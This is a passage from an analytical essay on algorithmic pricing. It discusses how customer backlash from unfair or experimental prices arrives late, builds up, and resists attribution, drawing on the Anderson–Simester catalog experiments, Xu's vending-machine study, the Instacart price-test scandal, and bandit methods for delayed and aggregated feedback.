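The most valuable customers, those who had bought most recently and at the highest prices, reacted most strongly. The retailer lost an average of more than $90 in revenue from each of them. They also bought less of its other products, and many stopped buying altogether. The apparent boycott lasted for all 28 months and reduced the retailer's profit by about $155,000. Anderson and Simester found the same pattern at a second firm that sold a different kind of product.

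The $155,000 loss comes to about $3 per customer in the experiment. A firm that looks only at the average customer could easily overlook it, even though it was severe among the firm's best customers. The loss is much easier to detect among the full-price buyers, where, by the formula above, a gap between 27% and 34% takes only about 700 customers per group to detect, provided the firm waits long enough for the gap to appear. But people order from a catalog irregularly, so for the first few months the firm can't tell a customer who has stopped buying from one who doesn't need anything.

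An algorithm running the same discount would also have misattributed the loss. It would have credited the low price with every sale it produced. The lost orders were those of earlier buyers who had paid the high price, and the algorithm would already have recorded their purchases as successes. Neither price would have offended anyone if the retailer had charged it throughout. The standard bandit model assigns a reward to each price separately, so it cannot represent a cost that comes from charging both.

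Some shoppers take a steep discount as a sign of poor quality, and they may have stopped buying for that reason rather than because they felt cheated. Anderson and Simester say they ruled out alternative explanations, and the pattern supports them, since everyone who gets the catalog sees the same discounts but only recent buyers have just overpaid. However, buyers who pay full price may also care more about quality, so the pattern alone doesn't rule out the quality explanation.

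The delayed effects of a discount can also be beneficial. In three field experiments with another catalog business, published in 2004, Anderson and Simester found that deeper discounts reduced later purchases by established customers but increased those by first-time customers. A firm with mostly new customers could run the same test and find that deeper discounts increase later purchases overall.

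### When a short test exaggerates the harm

Customers also get used to prices. A price increase hurts most while people still remember the old price, so a short test can make it look worse than it is. Researchers model this by adding the reference price, r, to the demand curve. In *Dynamic Pricing and Learning with Long-term Reference Effects* (2024), expected demand is

D(p, r) = b − a·p + η⁺ · (r − p)⁺ − η⁻ · (p − r)⁺.

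The first two terms are an ordinary demand curve. The ⁺ after a bracket means that the bracket is replaced by zero when it is negative. Demand rises by η⁺ for each dollar the price is below the reference price, and falls by η⁻ for each dollar it is above.

The shop in the earlier example pays $2 per unit and, leaving out the backlash term, sells 100 − 10p units a week. Customers are used to $4, and η⁻ is 10. At $4 the shop sells 60 units and earns $120 a week. If it raises the price to $5, it sells only 40 units at first and still earns $120, so a short test shows no gain. Once customers regard $5 as normal, it sells 50 units and earns $150. If the shop took the first weeks as typical, it would conclude that each extra dollar reduces weekly sales by 20 units, when the lasting reduction is 10. It would then set its price at $4.50 instead of $6 and earn $137.50 a week in the long run instead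 of $160.

In *Reference-Dependent Pricing*, Xu (2026) observed this kind of adjustment at 818 US vending machine locations. The machines sell fresh food, mostly in places with little direct competition, and prices had been stable for more than eight months. Xu randomly assigned 286 locations to a 3% price increase, 165 to a 6% increase, and the other 367 to no change. The higher prices lasted three to six months.

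Customers see a machine's prices only after they activate its screen, so Xu could separate people who stayed away from people who saw the price and didn't buy. At the locations that raised prices by 3% in August 2024, the number of people activating the screen fell sharply, then recovered over the following months. The share of them who bought something also fell, and recovered less. By the end of this stage, the increase had no statistically detectable effect on total sales or revenue, though a two-week test would have captured mostly the initial drop.

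In a second stage, Xu tested whether customers' expectations had changed. On Monday and Tuesday afternoons in March and April 2025, some machines from all three groups charged 7% less than the original price. The customers now faced the same price but were used to different ones. Those used to a price 10% higher brought in 1% to 3% more revenue. The effect was clear in the first four weeks but undetectable in the next four, which fits with customers getting used to the discount.

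The higher prices may have driven away the most price-sensitive customers. Xu can't rule this out for individuals, because the machines identify people only when they buy. But if this were the whole explanation, the machines with higher prices should have sold less during the discount, and they sold more.

Xu then estimated a demand model from these data and used it to simulate what a firm loses by trusting a standard A/B test, here a randomized comparison between running a promotion and not running one. The profits below are the model's predictions.

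| How the simulated firm sets prices | Daily profit per machine | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the prices used in a 30-day A/B test | $15.02 | – |
| Chooses new prices from demand estimated in that test | $10.52 | −30% |
| Uses the correct price sensitivity, ignores reference prices | $18.20 | +21% |
| Also plans for changes in reference prices | $19.19 | +28% |

The firm that optimizes on its own test data does worse than one that leaves its prices alone. Xu explains that the test mixes customers' dislike of paying more than they expected with their lasting sensitivity to price, so demand appears more elastic than it is. By the textbook rule, a firm that overestimates elasticity should charge too little, but Xu reports that the simulated firm raises its regular price too far and leaves too small a gap between its regular and promotional prices. The 30% loss therefore also reflects other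 faults in the fitted demand curve.

Xu's data don't show that customers get used to every kind of price increase. An increase of 3% or 6% for everyone at a machine breaks no obvious fairness norm, and people might not adjust in the same way to a surcharge for being in a hurry. Still, the experiment shows that a short test can mislead in either direction. Surprise at a new price fades after the test, which biases the early results toward pessimism, but customers also keep leaving, which biases them toward optimism. A firm with only two weeks of data doesn't know which effect is larger, so it can't correct its estimate even roughly.

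### Pricing models that look beyond the sale

Several recent models drop the assumption that a customer either buys or doesn't, then leaves forever. They add a state, which is a summary of the past that affects future sales and that today's price can change. *Dynamic Pricing and Learning with Long-term Reference Effects* also changes the standard of comparison, measuring regret against the best pricing policy over time, because a low price today may reduce what customers are willing to pay tomorrow.

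In Zou, Li and Zheng (2026), *Pricing Today, Shaping Tomorrow*, the state might be a service firm's backlog of orders, which grows with each sale and makes later customers wait longer. The seller chooses the price that maximizes

(p + s) · D(p),

where s, the purchase shadow, is the future revenue expected after a sale minus the future revenue expected without one. Suppose each sale in the toy market also brings in $1 later on. At $3, two thirds of customers buy, so the seller expects $4 · 2/3 = $2.67 per customer. At $4, half of them buy, for an expected $5 · 1/2 = $2.50. The two prices used to tie, and now $3 is better. The software learns the purchase shadow from what happens after sales and after missed sales. In simulations of a firm with a backlog, it had 41.25% less regret than software that ignored the future.

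This could capture part of the value of keeping a customer, but it doesn't capture resentment. The seller has to observe the state, and a backlog is much easier to observe than a customer's mood. The more serious limitation is that in the model by Zou and colleagues, the price affects the future only through whether the customer buys. A customer who pays a fair price and one who pays an offensive price therefore have the same expected future, so the model leaves out the backlash cost, which is the difference between those futures. Zou and colleagues cite work that relaxes parts of this, by den Boer and Keskin (2022) on sellers who can't observe the reference price and by Kostami and Koenigsberg (2026) on firms that have to learn how customers join and leave.

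Xie (2026), in *When Trade Produces Knowledge*, lets the price itself do the damage. The model includes a measure of distrust, r, which changes from one period to the next according to

next r = ρ·r + γ·a,

up to some maximum. Here a is the amount by which the price exceeds a restrained one, γ is the distrust that each extra dollar creates, and ρ, which is less than 1, is the share of old distrust that persists. The higher r is, the less buyers will pay. Distrust grows even when the customer rejects the offer, since she has still seen the price. Lost sales also deprive the firm of information about how well its product suits people, so aggressive pricing slows down learning as well.

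An example with invented values shows why a short test captures so little of this. If ρ is 0.9 per week, γ is 1, and the firm charges $1 too much every week, distrust is 1 after the first week and 1.9 after the second, and it keeps rising towards 10. A two-week test therefore ends before a fifth of that distrust has built up.

Xie has no field data, so nobody knows which values of ρ and γ are realistic. A firm could estimate them only from a test long enough for trust to wear down and recover. In Anderson and Simester's catalog experiment, 28 months was too short to see the recovery.

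## Scandals that are rare and uneven in size

Distrust that builds up slowly lowers sales a little every week, whereas a firm may go years without losing anything to a scandal and then lose a great deal at once. To learn the average cost of scandals, the firm has to estimate how often they happen and how much each one costs. But it has few scandals to count, and its records usually don't include the most expensive ones, which account for most of the average cost.

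### Counting events that seldom happen

In the grocery example, the rule that breaks a fairness norm has a 1-in-150 chance each week of causing a scandal. If one week's luck doesn't affect the next, the chance of getting through n weeks without a scandal is

P(no scandal in n weeks) = (149/150)^n.

For 52 weeks this comes to 71%. For the app to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one scandal, the result must fall to 5%, which gives

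n = ln 0.05 / ln(149/150) ≈ 448 weeks,

or more than eight and a half years. The app would fill about 90 million orders in that time, but the orders don't speed up the learning. A scandal hits the whole firm or doesn't happen, so each week counts as one observation however many people shop.

A clean record is therefore weak evidence that a rule is safe. After n weeks without a scandal, the highest weekly risk that fits the data at 95% confidence is about 3/n. After one clean year, that risk is about 1 in 17. At $9 million per scandal, the expected loss could be as high as $520,000 a week, or 13 times what the rule earns. The rule breaks even at one scandal every 225 weeks. To show with the same confidence that scandals are rarer than that, the app would need about 675 weeks, or 13 years, without one.

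The first scandal shows that the risk exists, but it gives a poor estimate of the average weekly cost. If it comes in week 10, the app has lost an average of $900,000 a week. If it comes in week 400, the average is $22,500, and the rule still seems profitable because it earns $40,000 a week. There is a 22% chance that the first scandal comes after week 225, in which case the rule looks profitable even after subtracting the scandal's cost.

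More scandals would narrow the range. The number of scandals in a long period varies by roughly its own square root, so after k scandals the 95% margin of error is about 1.96/√k of the rate. Reducing the margin to half the rate takes about 15 scandals, or 44 years. Even then, the estimate might be too imprecise to show whether to keep the rule. The true rate is 1 in 150, so the estimate could fall anywhere between 1 in 300 and 1 in 100, and that range includes the break-even rate of 1 in 225. Reducing the margin to a third takes about 35 scandals, or a century. No manager would keep a rule through 35 scandals, or probably through two, so a real firm decides based on one scandal or none.

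### When one scandal costs far more than the rest

So far we have assumed that every scandal costs the same. Suppose instead that nine scandals in ten cost $1 million and the tenth costs $81 million. The average is still $9 million, and the expected cost of the rule is still $60,000 a week.

Five scandals take about 14 years, and there is a 59% chance (0.9⁵) that all of them are small. In that case, even an app with the correct scandal rate, one per 150 weeks, will estimate their cost at $1 million / 150, or about $6,700 a week. The rule gains $40,000 a week before scandals, so it will seem to make more than $33,000 a week when it actually loses $20,000. If one of the five is large, the average cost per scandal rises to $17 million and the estimate to $113,000 a week. No record of five scandals can produce an estimate near the true $60,000.

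The number of scandals needed to estimate the average weekly cost to within a fraction ε is roughly

k ≈ (1.96/ε)² · E[X²] / (E[X])²,

where X is the cost of one scandal and E means the average. If all scandals cost the same, the last ratio is 1 and only their frequency matters. With the uneven costs it is 8.1, so the app needs about eight times as many scandals.

| Precision wanted | Every scandal costs $9m | One in ten costs $81m, the rest $1m |
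|---|---|---|
| Within a half | 15 scandals, 44 years | 125 scandals, 360 years |
| Within a third | 35 scandals, 100 years | 280 scandals, 809 years |

Real scandals don't come in two sizes. Statisticians call a distribution heavy-tailed if extreme values are rare but much more common than a bell curve would allow. The standard example is the power law,

P(X > x) = (m/x)^α,

where m is the smallest possible cost and a lower α means a heavier tail. With m at $3 million and α at 1.5, the average scandal again costs $9 million, but 81% of scandals cost less than that. One in a thousand costs more than $300 million, and these alone account for a tenth of the average. When α is 2 or less, E[X²] is infinite, and the formula above gives no finite answer. The estimate still approaches the true average, but more slowly than the formula assumes.

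A real firm can't lose more than it is worth, so its losses have an upper limit. That is little help in practice if the limit is far above any loss in its records.

### What robust estimators can repair

An $81 million loss violates the optimistic pricing rule's assumption that every reward falls within a known range. Bandit algorithms for heavy-tailed rewards replace the ordinary average with an estimate that extreme values can't easily distort. One such estimate, the median of means, splits the data into equal blocks, averages each block, and takes the median of those averages, so a single extreme value distorts only one block's average.

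If the rewards have a standard deviation σ, the error of this estimate is, with probability 1 − δ, at most

C · σ · √(ln(1/δ) / n),

where n is the number of observations and C is a constant. This has the same form as the usual margin, so the optimistic rule works almost as well as it does when rewards have a known range. There are versions for infinite σ too, but their margins shrink more slowly. For a power law with α at 1.5, halving the margin takes about eight times as much data, compared with four times for ordinary rewards.

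These methods help when extreme values are a distraction. If a caterer happens to place a $20,000 order while the app is testing a new price, the median of means keeps that one order from making the price look much better than it is. With backlash, however, the firm needs to measure the extreme values. In the version in which every scandal costs $9 million, the app should expect three or four scandals in ten years. If those 520 weeks of backlash costs are split into 13 blocks of 40, the median block contains a scandal only if at least seven blocks do, which has less than a 2% chance of happening. The robust estimate of the backlash cost is therefore more than 98% likely to be exactly zero, even though the scandals probably cost the app about $30 million.

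This doesn't contradict the guarantee, because the margin is larger than the cost the app is trying to estimate. The standard deviation is about $730,000 a week. Ten years of data reduce that to $32,000, but the constant and the logarithm make the margin several times larger. To compute the margin, the firm must supply an upper limit for σ, so it has to know in advance how bad scandals can be.

Optimistic software also adds this margin to the estimated reward, so the less data the app has on the scandals a rule may cause, the higher it rates the rule.

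### How much real scandals differ

There are no good public data on the financial cost of scandals, but there are some on the harm to brands. Hansen, Kupfer and Hennig-Thurau (2018), in *Brand crises in the digital age*, studied 78 firestorms, sudden masses of angry social media messages aimed at one company. They searched German tweets from 2012 to 2014 for the names of 700 major brands alongside "shitstorm", the usual German word for such an event, and kept cases in which at least ten tweets discussed the same event on one day.

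Hansen and colleagues also had daily brand scores for 60 of the firestorms from the market research company YouGov, which carried out about 1,950 interviews a day in Germany. The scores combine people's general impression of a brand with their opinions of its quality and value for money, among other things. The researchers fitted a trend to each brand's scores over the year before its firestorm, then extended the trend and compared it with the actual scores in the first seven days and again two years later.

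In the first week, 58% of the brands scored below the forecast, by an average of 3.4%. Two years later, 40% did, by an average of 6.9%. These shares are weaker evidence than they seem, because a forecast is about as likely to be too high as too low. If any shortfall counts as a decline, about half of the brands would have declined without a firestorm. Among 60 brands, chance alone could easily put 23 to 37 below the forecast, and the actual numbers were both within that range, at 35 in the first week and 24 two years later.

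Comparisons between firestorms are more convincing. Those with more tweets did more harm in both periods. Product or service failures did more harm than offensive advertising and other communication failures. Brands suffered more in the first week when the first tweet included a picture or, especially, a video, but the difference was not detectable after two years. The length of a firestorm and the amount of news coverage had no detectable effect on brand scores, although people were more likely to remember the cause of a long one. Even with hindsight, these characteristics and a few control variables together explained only 38% of the variation in short-term harm and 31% in long-term harm.

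The study's statistics also imply that a typical firestorm had about 370 tweets, while about one in six had more than 1,800 and one in six had fewer than 75. If the logarithms of these counts follow a bell curve, the average is about 1,340 tweets, and almost four in five firestorms are smaller than average. The ratio E[X²]/(E[X])² is then about 13, compared with 8.1 in the invented example. Tweet counts don't measure financial losses, but if losses vary as much as tweet counts do, the app would need about 200 scandals to estimate its average loss to within 50%.

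Pooling data from many firms captures more scandals, but even a large pool may contain few about pricing. Hansen and colleagues studied 700 brands over three years and found 78 firestorms, or about one per brand every 27 years. Only two were about a plain price increase, one at McDonald's and one at the online clothing marketplace Kleiderkreisel. Two cases are too few to estimate how much pricing scandals usually cost. Their frequency, about one per thousand brand-years, probably understates the risk for a firm whose software keeps trying out unfair prices, since most of the 700 brands presumably weren't doing that.

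### The Instacart price tests

The best-documented scandal about price experiments concerns Instacart, which delivers groceries from local stores. It bought Eversight, a maker of price-testing software, in 2022. According to Fortune's *Instacart ends a program that tested how much shoppers would pay* (2025), Instacart began offering the tests to retailers in 2023 and claimed that the software could raise a store's sales by 1% to 3%.

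Instacart randomly assigned shoppers to groups, by product category and location, and showed the groups different prices for the same item. Its website told retailers that shoppers "are not aware that they're in an experiment". Each shopper saw small price changes on only a few products, and the software combined the results from many shoppers and stores.

No shopper could have discovered the price differences alone. Someone who sees a dozen eggs for $4.79 has no reason to object, because the store may be charging everyone $4.79. The store breaches the fairness norm by showing customers different prices for the same eggs at the same moment, and she sees only her own price. If she compared notes with a friend the next day, they could attribute the difference to a price change or a different store. The cottage cheese boycott also came years after prices began to rise, but in that case every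 customer could read the price on the tub.

Exposing the tests therefore took an organized group of shoppers. The think tank Groundwork Collaborative, the consumer organization Consumer Reports and the nonprofit newsroom More Perfect Union ran five sessions in September 2025, described in Groundwork Collaborative's *Same Cart Different Price* (2025). In each session, volunteers went to the same store on Instacart at the same time, put the same 18 to 20 products in their carts, took screenshots of the prices, and stopped before paying. Four sessions took place by video call and one in a conference room. Volunteers chose pickup at the Safeway stores, so that delivery would not affect the prices, and entered the store's own address as the delivery address at the Target stores. Of 437 participants, 193 sent in data complete enough to use.

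| Finding at two Target and three Safeway stores | Result |
|---|---|
| Items shown at more than one price | 74% |
| Most prices seen for one item at one time | 5 |
| Average gap between lowest and highest price, for items that varied | 13% |
| Largest gap for one item | 23% |
| Average difference in the cost of the whole basket | about 7% |

The eggs cost $3.99, $4.28, $4.59, $4.69 or $4.79 at a Safeway in Washington, D.C., depending on the shopper. At a Safeway in Seattle, the same basket cost some people $114.34 and others $123.93. Shoppers mostly fell into distinct groups whose members saw identical prices throughout, including seven such groups at a Target in Saint Paul, Minnesota. In November 2025, a smaller check with 88 volunteers and two products found similar differences at Albertsons, Costco, Kroger and Sprouts.

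The volunteers were not a representative sample of Americans, and the investigators discarded more than half of the submissions. Neither problem casts much doubt on the main finding, because a few simultaneous screenshots are enough to prove that prices differed. The investigators' estimate that these differences could cost a family of four about $1,200 a year is less solid, because it applies the 7% difference to a whole year's groceries, as if the family always got the expensive basket. If Instacart assigned people at random in each new test, few families would have gotten that basket every time.

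Instacart said it assigned prices at random and used no personal or demographic data to do so. Food brands advertising on the platform could, however, use data on shoppers' behavior to target discounts. Instacart also said that only ten retail partners ran such tests, that the tests were short, and that most customers saw the standard price. The investigators tested whether age, race, gender, income or past use of Instacart predicted the prices people saw. They found only small differences that chance could explain, which is consistent with random assignment.

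Because Instacart assigned prices at random, it can rebut the accusation that it charged people according to who they were, but not the simpler objection that two people paid different prices for the same eggs. James (2026) reports in *Full list of companies FTC probing over "personalized pricing"* that 72% of recent Instacart users surveyed in September 2025 said they didn't want the company to charge users different prices for any reason. This makes the problem harder for an algorithm that experiments with prices, because the most reliable way to measure demand is to show randomly chosen customers different prices, which is what these users said they didn't want. Dropping the worst prices from the experiment would not have helped, because $3.99 and $4.79 were each acceptable if everyone paid them.

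The groups published their findings on December 9, 2025. Consumer Reports' *Instacart Stops Pricing Tests on Its Platform Amid Outrage From Customers* lists what followed. On the day of publication, a US senator announced a bill against personalized pricing, and within two weeks at least 12 members of Congress wrote to Instacart or the Federal Trade Commission. On December 17, Reuters reported that the commission had opened an investigation. Instacart ended all its item price tests on December 22, 13 days after publication. The company said the tests had "missed the mark for some customers" and again denied that they were surveillance pricing. In January 2026, New York's attorney general asked Instacart for more information about its pricing.

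A firm can face such a scandal without running any tests, as Target's case shows. The retailer said it had no business relationship with Instacart and did not set the prices on the platform. Instacart acknowledged that it had copied Target's public prices, added its own charge, and been testing how large that charge should be.

### Harm that stays hidden until someone finds it

When customers can't see that a firm is treating them unfairly, they have no reason to buy less. The mail-order catalog that charged more for larger sizes lost sales immediately, but Instacart's price changes were too small and scattered for shoppers to notice, so it got no such early warning. The expected cost of backlash then depended on how likely an outsider was to discover the practice. That likelihood depends on journalists, regulators and disclosure laws, and has little to do with the prices being tested. Instacart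 faced a real chance of discovery because it advertised the tests on its own website, yet they ran for more than two years before the investigation appeared.

The cost may also grow while a practice stays hidden. In another variation on the grocery example, the chance of discovery is still 1 in 150 each week, but the scandal costs $60,000 for every week that the app has used the rule, because more customers have overpaid by the time it becomes public. Discovery comes after 150 weeks on average, so the average scandal again costs $9 million. In week t, the expected loss is

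(1/150) · $60,000 · t = $400 · t.

The rule earns $40,000 a week, so it is worth using for the first 100 weeks and loses money after that. By week 300 the expected loss is $120,000 a week, but the app's sales look the same as they did in week 1. There is a 51% chance that nobody discovers the rule in the first 100 weeks. Standard bandit algorithms assume that an option's average reward stays the same, so the software would treat 100 good weeks as strong evidence for the rule just as it stops being worthwhile.

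That calculation assumes that the app is safe once it stops using the rule, but someone may discover an old test. The published findings on Instacart included figures for Target, although Instacart said its tests of Target prices had ended before the investigation appeared. If discovery is certain eventually, each week the app uses the rule adds $60,000 to the cost of the scandal, so the rule loses a net $20,000 a week from the start.

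Nobody knows whether real backlash grows in this way. Legal claims often do, since they depend on how many people a practice affected. But people who object to secret price tests on principle may be just as angry about six months of them as about two years. Nothing in the Instacart case shows that a shorter program would have caused less outrage.

### What the scandal cost Instacart

There appears to be no published estimate of how the scandal affected Instacart's orders or share price. The company's totals show no mass departure of customers. In the last quarter of 2025, orders rose 16% from a year earlier to 89.5 million. About 10 million people ordered in December, the month of the scandal, which was a record according to Instacart's *CART Q4 2025 Earnings Call*. In the third quarter of 2026, orders rose 10% to 91.4 million and the value of goods sold rose 15%, according to secwatch.observer's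 *Instacart to be acquired by DoorDash for ~$17B* (2026), an automated summary of a company filing.

This is evidence against the idea that every pricing scandal drives away large numbers of customers, but it can't rule out a smaller loss. Only about three weeks of the 2025 quarter came after the investigation, and the company was growing for several other reasons, including restaurant orders and closer ties with Costco. If Instacart had lost 1% of the quarter's orders to the scandal, growth would have been about 17% without it instead of 16%, and no outsider could have noticed the difference. That 1% would be about 895,000 orders. Instacart keeps 7.1% of an average $110 order as transaction revenue, so the loss would be about $7 million a quarter, before counting any lost advertising.

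Order growth slowed from 16% to 10% as the comparison with 2025 became harder, a slowdown that could be mistaken for a delayed reaction. Instacart had lowered the minimum order for subscribers to $10 in 2025, which brought in many small orders that year. At the start of 2026, it had already told investors to expect orders to grow more slowly than the value of goods sold.

Profit figures are misleading in a different way. Instacart's net income in the last quarter of 2025 fell 46% to $81 million, mainly because of legal and regulatory costs. These included a $60 million settlement with the Federal Trade Commission, announced on December 18, four days before Instacart ended the price tests. But the settlement was about claims of free delivery and how Instacart signed customers up for paid subscriptions. Someone who knew only the dates and amounts might well count it as part of the cost of the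 price tests.

The share price is no easier to interpret. The unrelated settlement and the report of an investigation into the price tests came one day apart, and Instacart spent $1.1 billion that quarter buying back its own shares. On October 29, 2026, DoorDash, a rival delivery company, announced that it would buy Instacart for about $17 billion, at a price per share 26% above the closing price a week earlier. Since then the share price has largely reflected the offer and the chance that it will go through.

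The effect on retailers is also uncertain. Instacart never named its ten partners, which lost a tool meant to increase their sales. Some grocers on the platform, including Hy-Vee and Raley's, have since begun charging the same prices online as in their stores. Instacart said it was encouraging this as it ended the tests, but it also had a commercial reason to do so, because it found that stores without online markups grew faster and kept more customers. Retailers and food brands may still use the platform to test promotions and discounts. People in the Canadian surveys objected less to losing a discount than to paying a surcharge, so these tests may be safer, though they can also leave two shoppers paying different amounts for the same eggs.

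Regulators may still add to the cost. In October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission ordered nine companies, including Instacart and DoorDash, to explain how they set prices. James notes that this is a study, not an accusation. It could still affect the takeover. Antitrust observers quoted in Law360's *Tech Prices, Driver Networks Hang Over DoorDash Tie-Up* expect regulators to examine the deal closely, partly because the two companies' businesses overlap and partly because the pricing inquiry began at the same time. If the takeover fails, Instacart's shareholders could lose a premium worth about $3.5 billion, and it would be very hard to tell how much of that loss, if any, resulted from showing people different prices for eggs.

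## Finding which price caused the outrage

Attribution means working out which action caused a loss. Without it, a pricing algorithm can't learn from the loss, however quickly the loss arrives. Losses from backlash are hard to attribute because a firm has many prices in force at once, the loss often arrives as a single total for the whole firm, and the cause may not be a price.

Having many prices is a problem even for a firm that keeps perfect records. Suppose the grocery app has 1,000 pricing rules and switches each one on or off at random every week. One of them can cause a scandal, with a chance of 1 in 150 in each week it is on. When the first scandal breaks, about 500 rules are on, and any of them could be responsible. The next scandal clears about half of the remaining suspects, and so on. After k scandals, the expected number of innocent rules still under suspicion is

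999 / 2^k,

which falls below one only after ten scandals. The harmful rule is on half the time, so a scandal comes every 300 weeks on average, and ten of them take about 58 years. A real firm would more likely switch off all 500 suspects after the first scandal, much as Instacart ended all its item price tests, and never find out which of them mattered.

### Learning when only the total is visible

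The methods for delayed feedback described earlier need a label that links each late result to the price behind it. Pike-Burke, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Bandits with Delayed, Aggregated Anonymous Feedback*, asked what happens without the label. In their model, the software chooses one option per round, and each choice produces a reward between 0 and 1 that arrives after a random delay. At the end of round t the software observes only

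X_t = sum of all rewards, from this or any earlier round, that arrive in round t.

The algorithm receives only the sum of the rewards, with no record of how many there were or which options produced them. Costs can also arrive as a combined total. Suppose an app loses $50,000 in week 10, and $40,000 of that comes from a pricing rule it dropped in week 6. Its accounts show only a $50,000 loss in a week when a different rule was in force.

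The remedy is to switch prices less often. The optimistic rule may change the price with every customer, which mixes the results of all the prices. The algorithm by Pike-Burke and colleagues works in phases. In each phase it uses every remaining price for a long block of consecutive rounds, so that most of the feedback that arrives during a block comes from the price in use. It then averages the totals from each price's blocks and drops any price whose average is more than a set tolerance below the best. The tolerance starts at 0.5 and halves after every phase, while the blocks get longer so that the averages become accurate enough for finer comparisons. Between phases the algorithm uses one of the remaining prices for a while and ignores the results, so that late feedback from the old phase can arrive without being counted in the new one.

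A block's total goes wrong only at its edges. Some of the previous option's results arrive after the block begins, and some of the current option's results arrive after it ends. On average, this shifts the block's average by at most

expected delay / block length.

If the expected delay is 13 weeks, the average over a 130-week block is off by at most 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. The error is smaller when the options used in consecutive blocks are about equally good, because late results from earlier blocks then roughly replace the results that arrive after the block ends.

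For K options and T rounds, Pike-Burke and colleagues prove that regret is at most of the order of

√(K · T · ln K) + K · E[τ] · ln T,

where E[τ] is the expected delay. With labels, the delay adds about K · E[τ], so losing the labels multiplies that part by only ln T. Even this factor disappears if the software knows a maximum delay and that maximum is not too long. In theory, then, a firm can do without labels almost for free.

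However, the algorithm needs many rounds. Pike-Burke and colleagues simulated a choice between two options that succeed 50% and 60% of the time, over 250,000 rounds. Their algorithm's regret settled at a constant multiple of the regret with labels. But when delays averaged 50 rounds and varied widely, one version had only just dropped the worse option by the end of the run. A firm that gets one total a week would need about 4,800 years to complete 250,000 rounds. Hourly totals would cut this to 29 years, but an average delay of 50 rounds would then be only about two days.

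The algorithm also requires the expected delay, or at least an upper limit for it, to set the length of its blocks. Instacart's tests ran for more than two years before the outrage, and Israeli shoppers boycotted cottage cheese almost five years after its price began to rise. A firm that assumed a delay of a few weeks would have switched to another option before the outrage, and its algorithm would have attributed the outrage to that option.

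### Costs that arrive in parts

Backlash seldom arrives all at once. A customer may cancel an order this week, complain next week and leave a month later. Cesa-Bianchi, Cesari and colleagues (2022), in *Nonstochastic Bandits with Composite Anonymous Feedback*, let the cost of each choice spread over up to d + 1 consecutive rounds. If I_t is the option used in round t, the software observes

ℓ_t⁽⁰⁾(I_t) + ℓ_{t−1}⁽¹⁾(I_{t−1}) + … + ℓ_{t−d}⁽ᵈ⁾(I_{t−d}),

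where the number in brackets above each ℓ gives how many rounds late that part of the cost arrives. The model is adversarial, meaning that costs need not follow any stable pattern. An imaginary opponent who knows how the algorithm works may choose them to do as much harm as possible, provided the opponent fixes them before the run starts.

To see why this needs long blocks, suppose the grocery app loses orders because of the bad publicity from each week of the rush surcharge, and those losses are spread evenly over the next 26 weeks. The app alternates between the surcharge and the old policy for all its customers, in blocks of equal length, and compares its losses in the two kinds of block.

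| Length of each block | Harm that falls in surcharge blocks | Harm that falls in old-policy blocks | Measured difference, as a share of the true one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 weeks | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| 52 weeks | 75% | 25% | 50% |
| 104 weeks | 87.5% | 12.5% | 75% |
| 260 weeks | 95% | 5% | 90% |

The app would find no difference with half-year blocks, because it would attribute half of the surcharge's harm to the old policy. Even five-year blocks would understate the harm by a tenth.

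Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues solve this by ignoring the rounds in which costs from an earlier option may still be arriving. Their algorithm keeps the same option for a block of at least 2d + 1 rounds and learns only from the last d + 1, when every cost comes from that option. It varies the length of the blocks at random, because an opponent who knew which rounds would be ignored could put the largest costs there. For the app, d is 26, so each block lasts at least 53 weeks and the software learns from the last 27. Comparing two policies once takes at least two years, and any other change between the first year and the second can be mistaken for a difference between the policies. Such changes average out only over many blocks.

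The regret is on the order of √((d + 1) · K · T), and Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do much better. With labels it would be √((d + K) · T). Over ten years, or 520 weeks, a firm with two policies and a maximum delay of 26 weeks could lose about 168 weeks' worth of the largest possible cost without labels and 121 with them, ignoring constants. With ten policies the figures are 375 and 137. The lack of labels therefore matters more when a firm compares more prices, and a limit of 375 weeks out of 520 guarantees very little.

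Later researchers removed the need to know the maximum delay, but the regret then grows like T^(2/3), according to *Adversarial Bandits with Multi-User Delayed Feedback* (2023). *Stochastic Submodular Bandits with Delayed Composite Anonymous Bandit Feedback* (2023) observes that all the work on this kind of feedback relies on repeating an action in blocks long enough to extract information from the totals, which is unnecessary when results have labels.

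Another approach is to give the software extra information about each choice. *Optimistic Online Learning for Coding Agents with Aggregate Feedback* (2026) concerns software that picks a policy for steering a coding agent at each turn of a task but learns only the total reward. Before each turn, the software receives a prediction of how well every policy would do. In pricing, the equivalent would be a forecast of how much each price would offend people.

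### Anger that builds up before it breaks out

The method of Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues assumes that the loss from each choice is fixed in advance and that the losses add up. Losses from outrage probably meet neither condition. One post can release anger that has built up over many prices, so the loss from a price depends on the prices before it.

Suppose the app introduces five unpopular rules one after another. Each adds 2 points to the public's anger, the anger doesn't fade, and a $9 million scandal breaks out when it reaches 10 points. Software that attributes the loss to the newest rule would assign the whole $9 million to the fifth, so changing which rule came last would change the result. But removing any one rule would have kept the anger at 8 points and prevented the scandal. By that reasoning, each rule cost $9 million, for a total of $45 million. Dividing the loss equally gives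 $1.8 million each. Testing each rule alone, starting from no anger, would have shown no loss from any of them, because the anger would have reached only 2 points each time.

To decide whether to add a rule, the app needs a measure of how much anger has already built up. A rule added at 8 points costs $9 million, while one added at 0 points costs nothing immediately but brings the scandal closer.

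Wan, Sun and Zhang (2022), in *Bounded Memory Adversarial Bandits with Composite Anonymous Delayed Feedback*, studied costs that depend on earlier choices. They construct a case with two options in which the observed costs never reveal which option is better. In odd weeks the better option costs 0 and the worse one costs 1, but the cost arrives a week late. In even weeks both options cost 1 if the firm used the better one the week before, and 0 if it used the worse one. The costs arriving in an even week therefore always total 1, and the firm observes 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on, whatever it does. If regret compares each choice with the alternative in the same week, holding the past fixed, every algorithm's regret grows in proportion to T, the number of weeks.

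That measure is strange here, because a firm would incur the same total cost by using either option throughout. Wan and colleagues prefer policy regret, which compares the algorithm's total cost with the cost of using one option from the start. If costs depend only on a limited number of recent choices, an algorithm can keep policy regret to the order of T^(2/3), which is the best possible in general. It again repeats each option in blocks, which must be longer than both the maximum delay and the number of recent choices that affect costs. Customers who felt cheated in Anderson and Simester's catalog experiment were still buying less after 28 months, so each block may need to run for years.

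### Why a randomized test can show no difference

A firm with thousands of customers would normally run a randomized test instead of trying prices one after another. The test's records link each departing customer to the price she saw. The test fails when the harm reaches customers who never saw the price.

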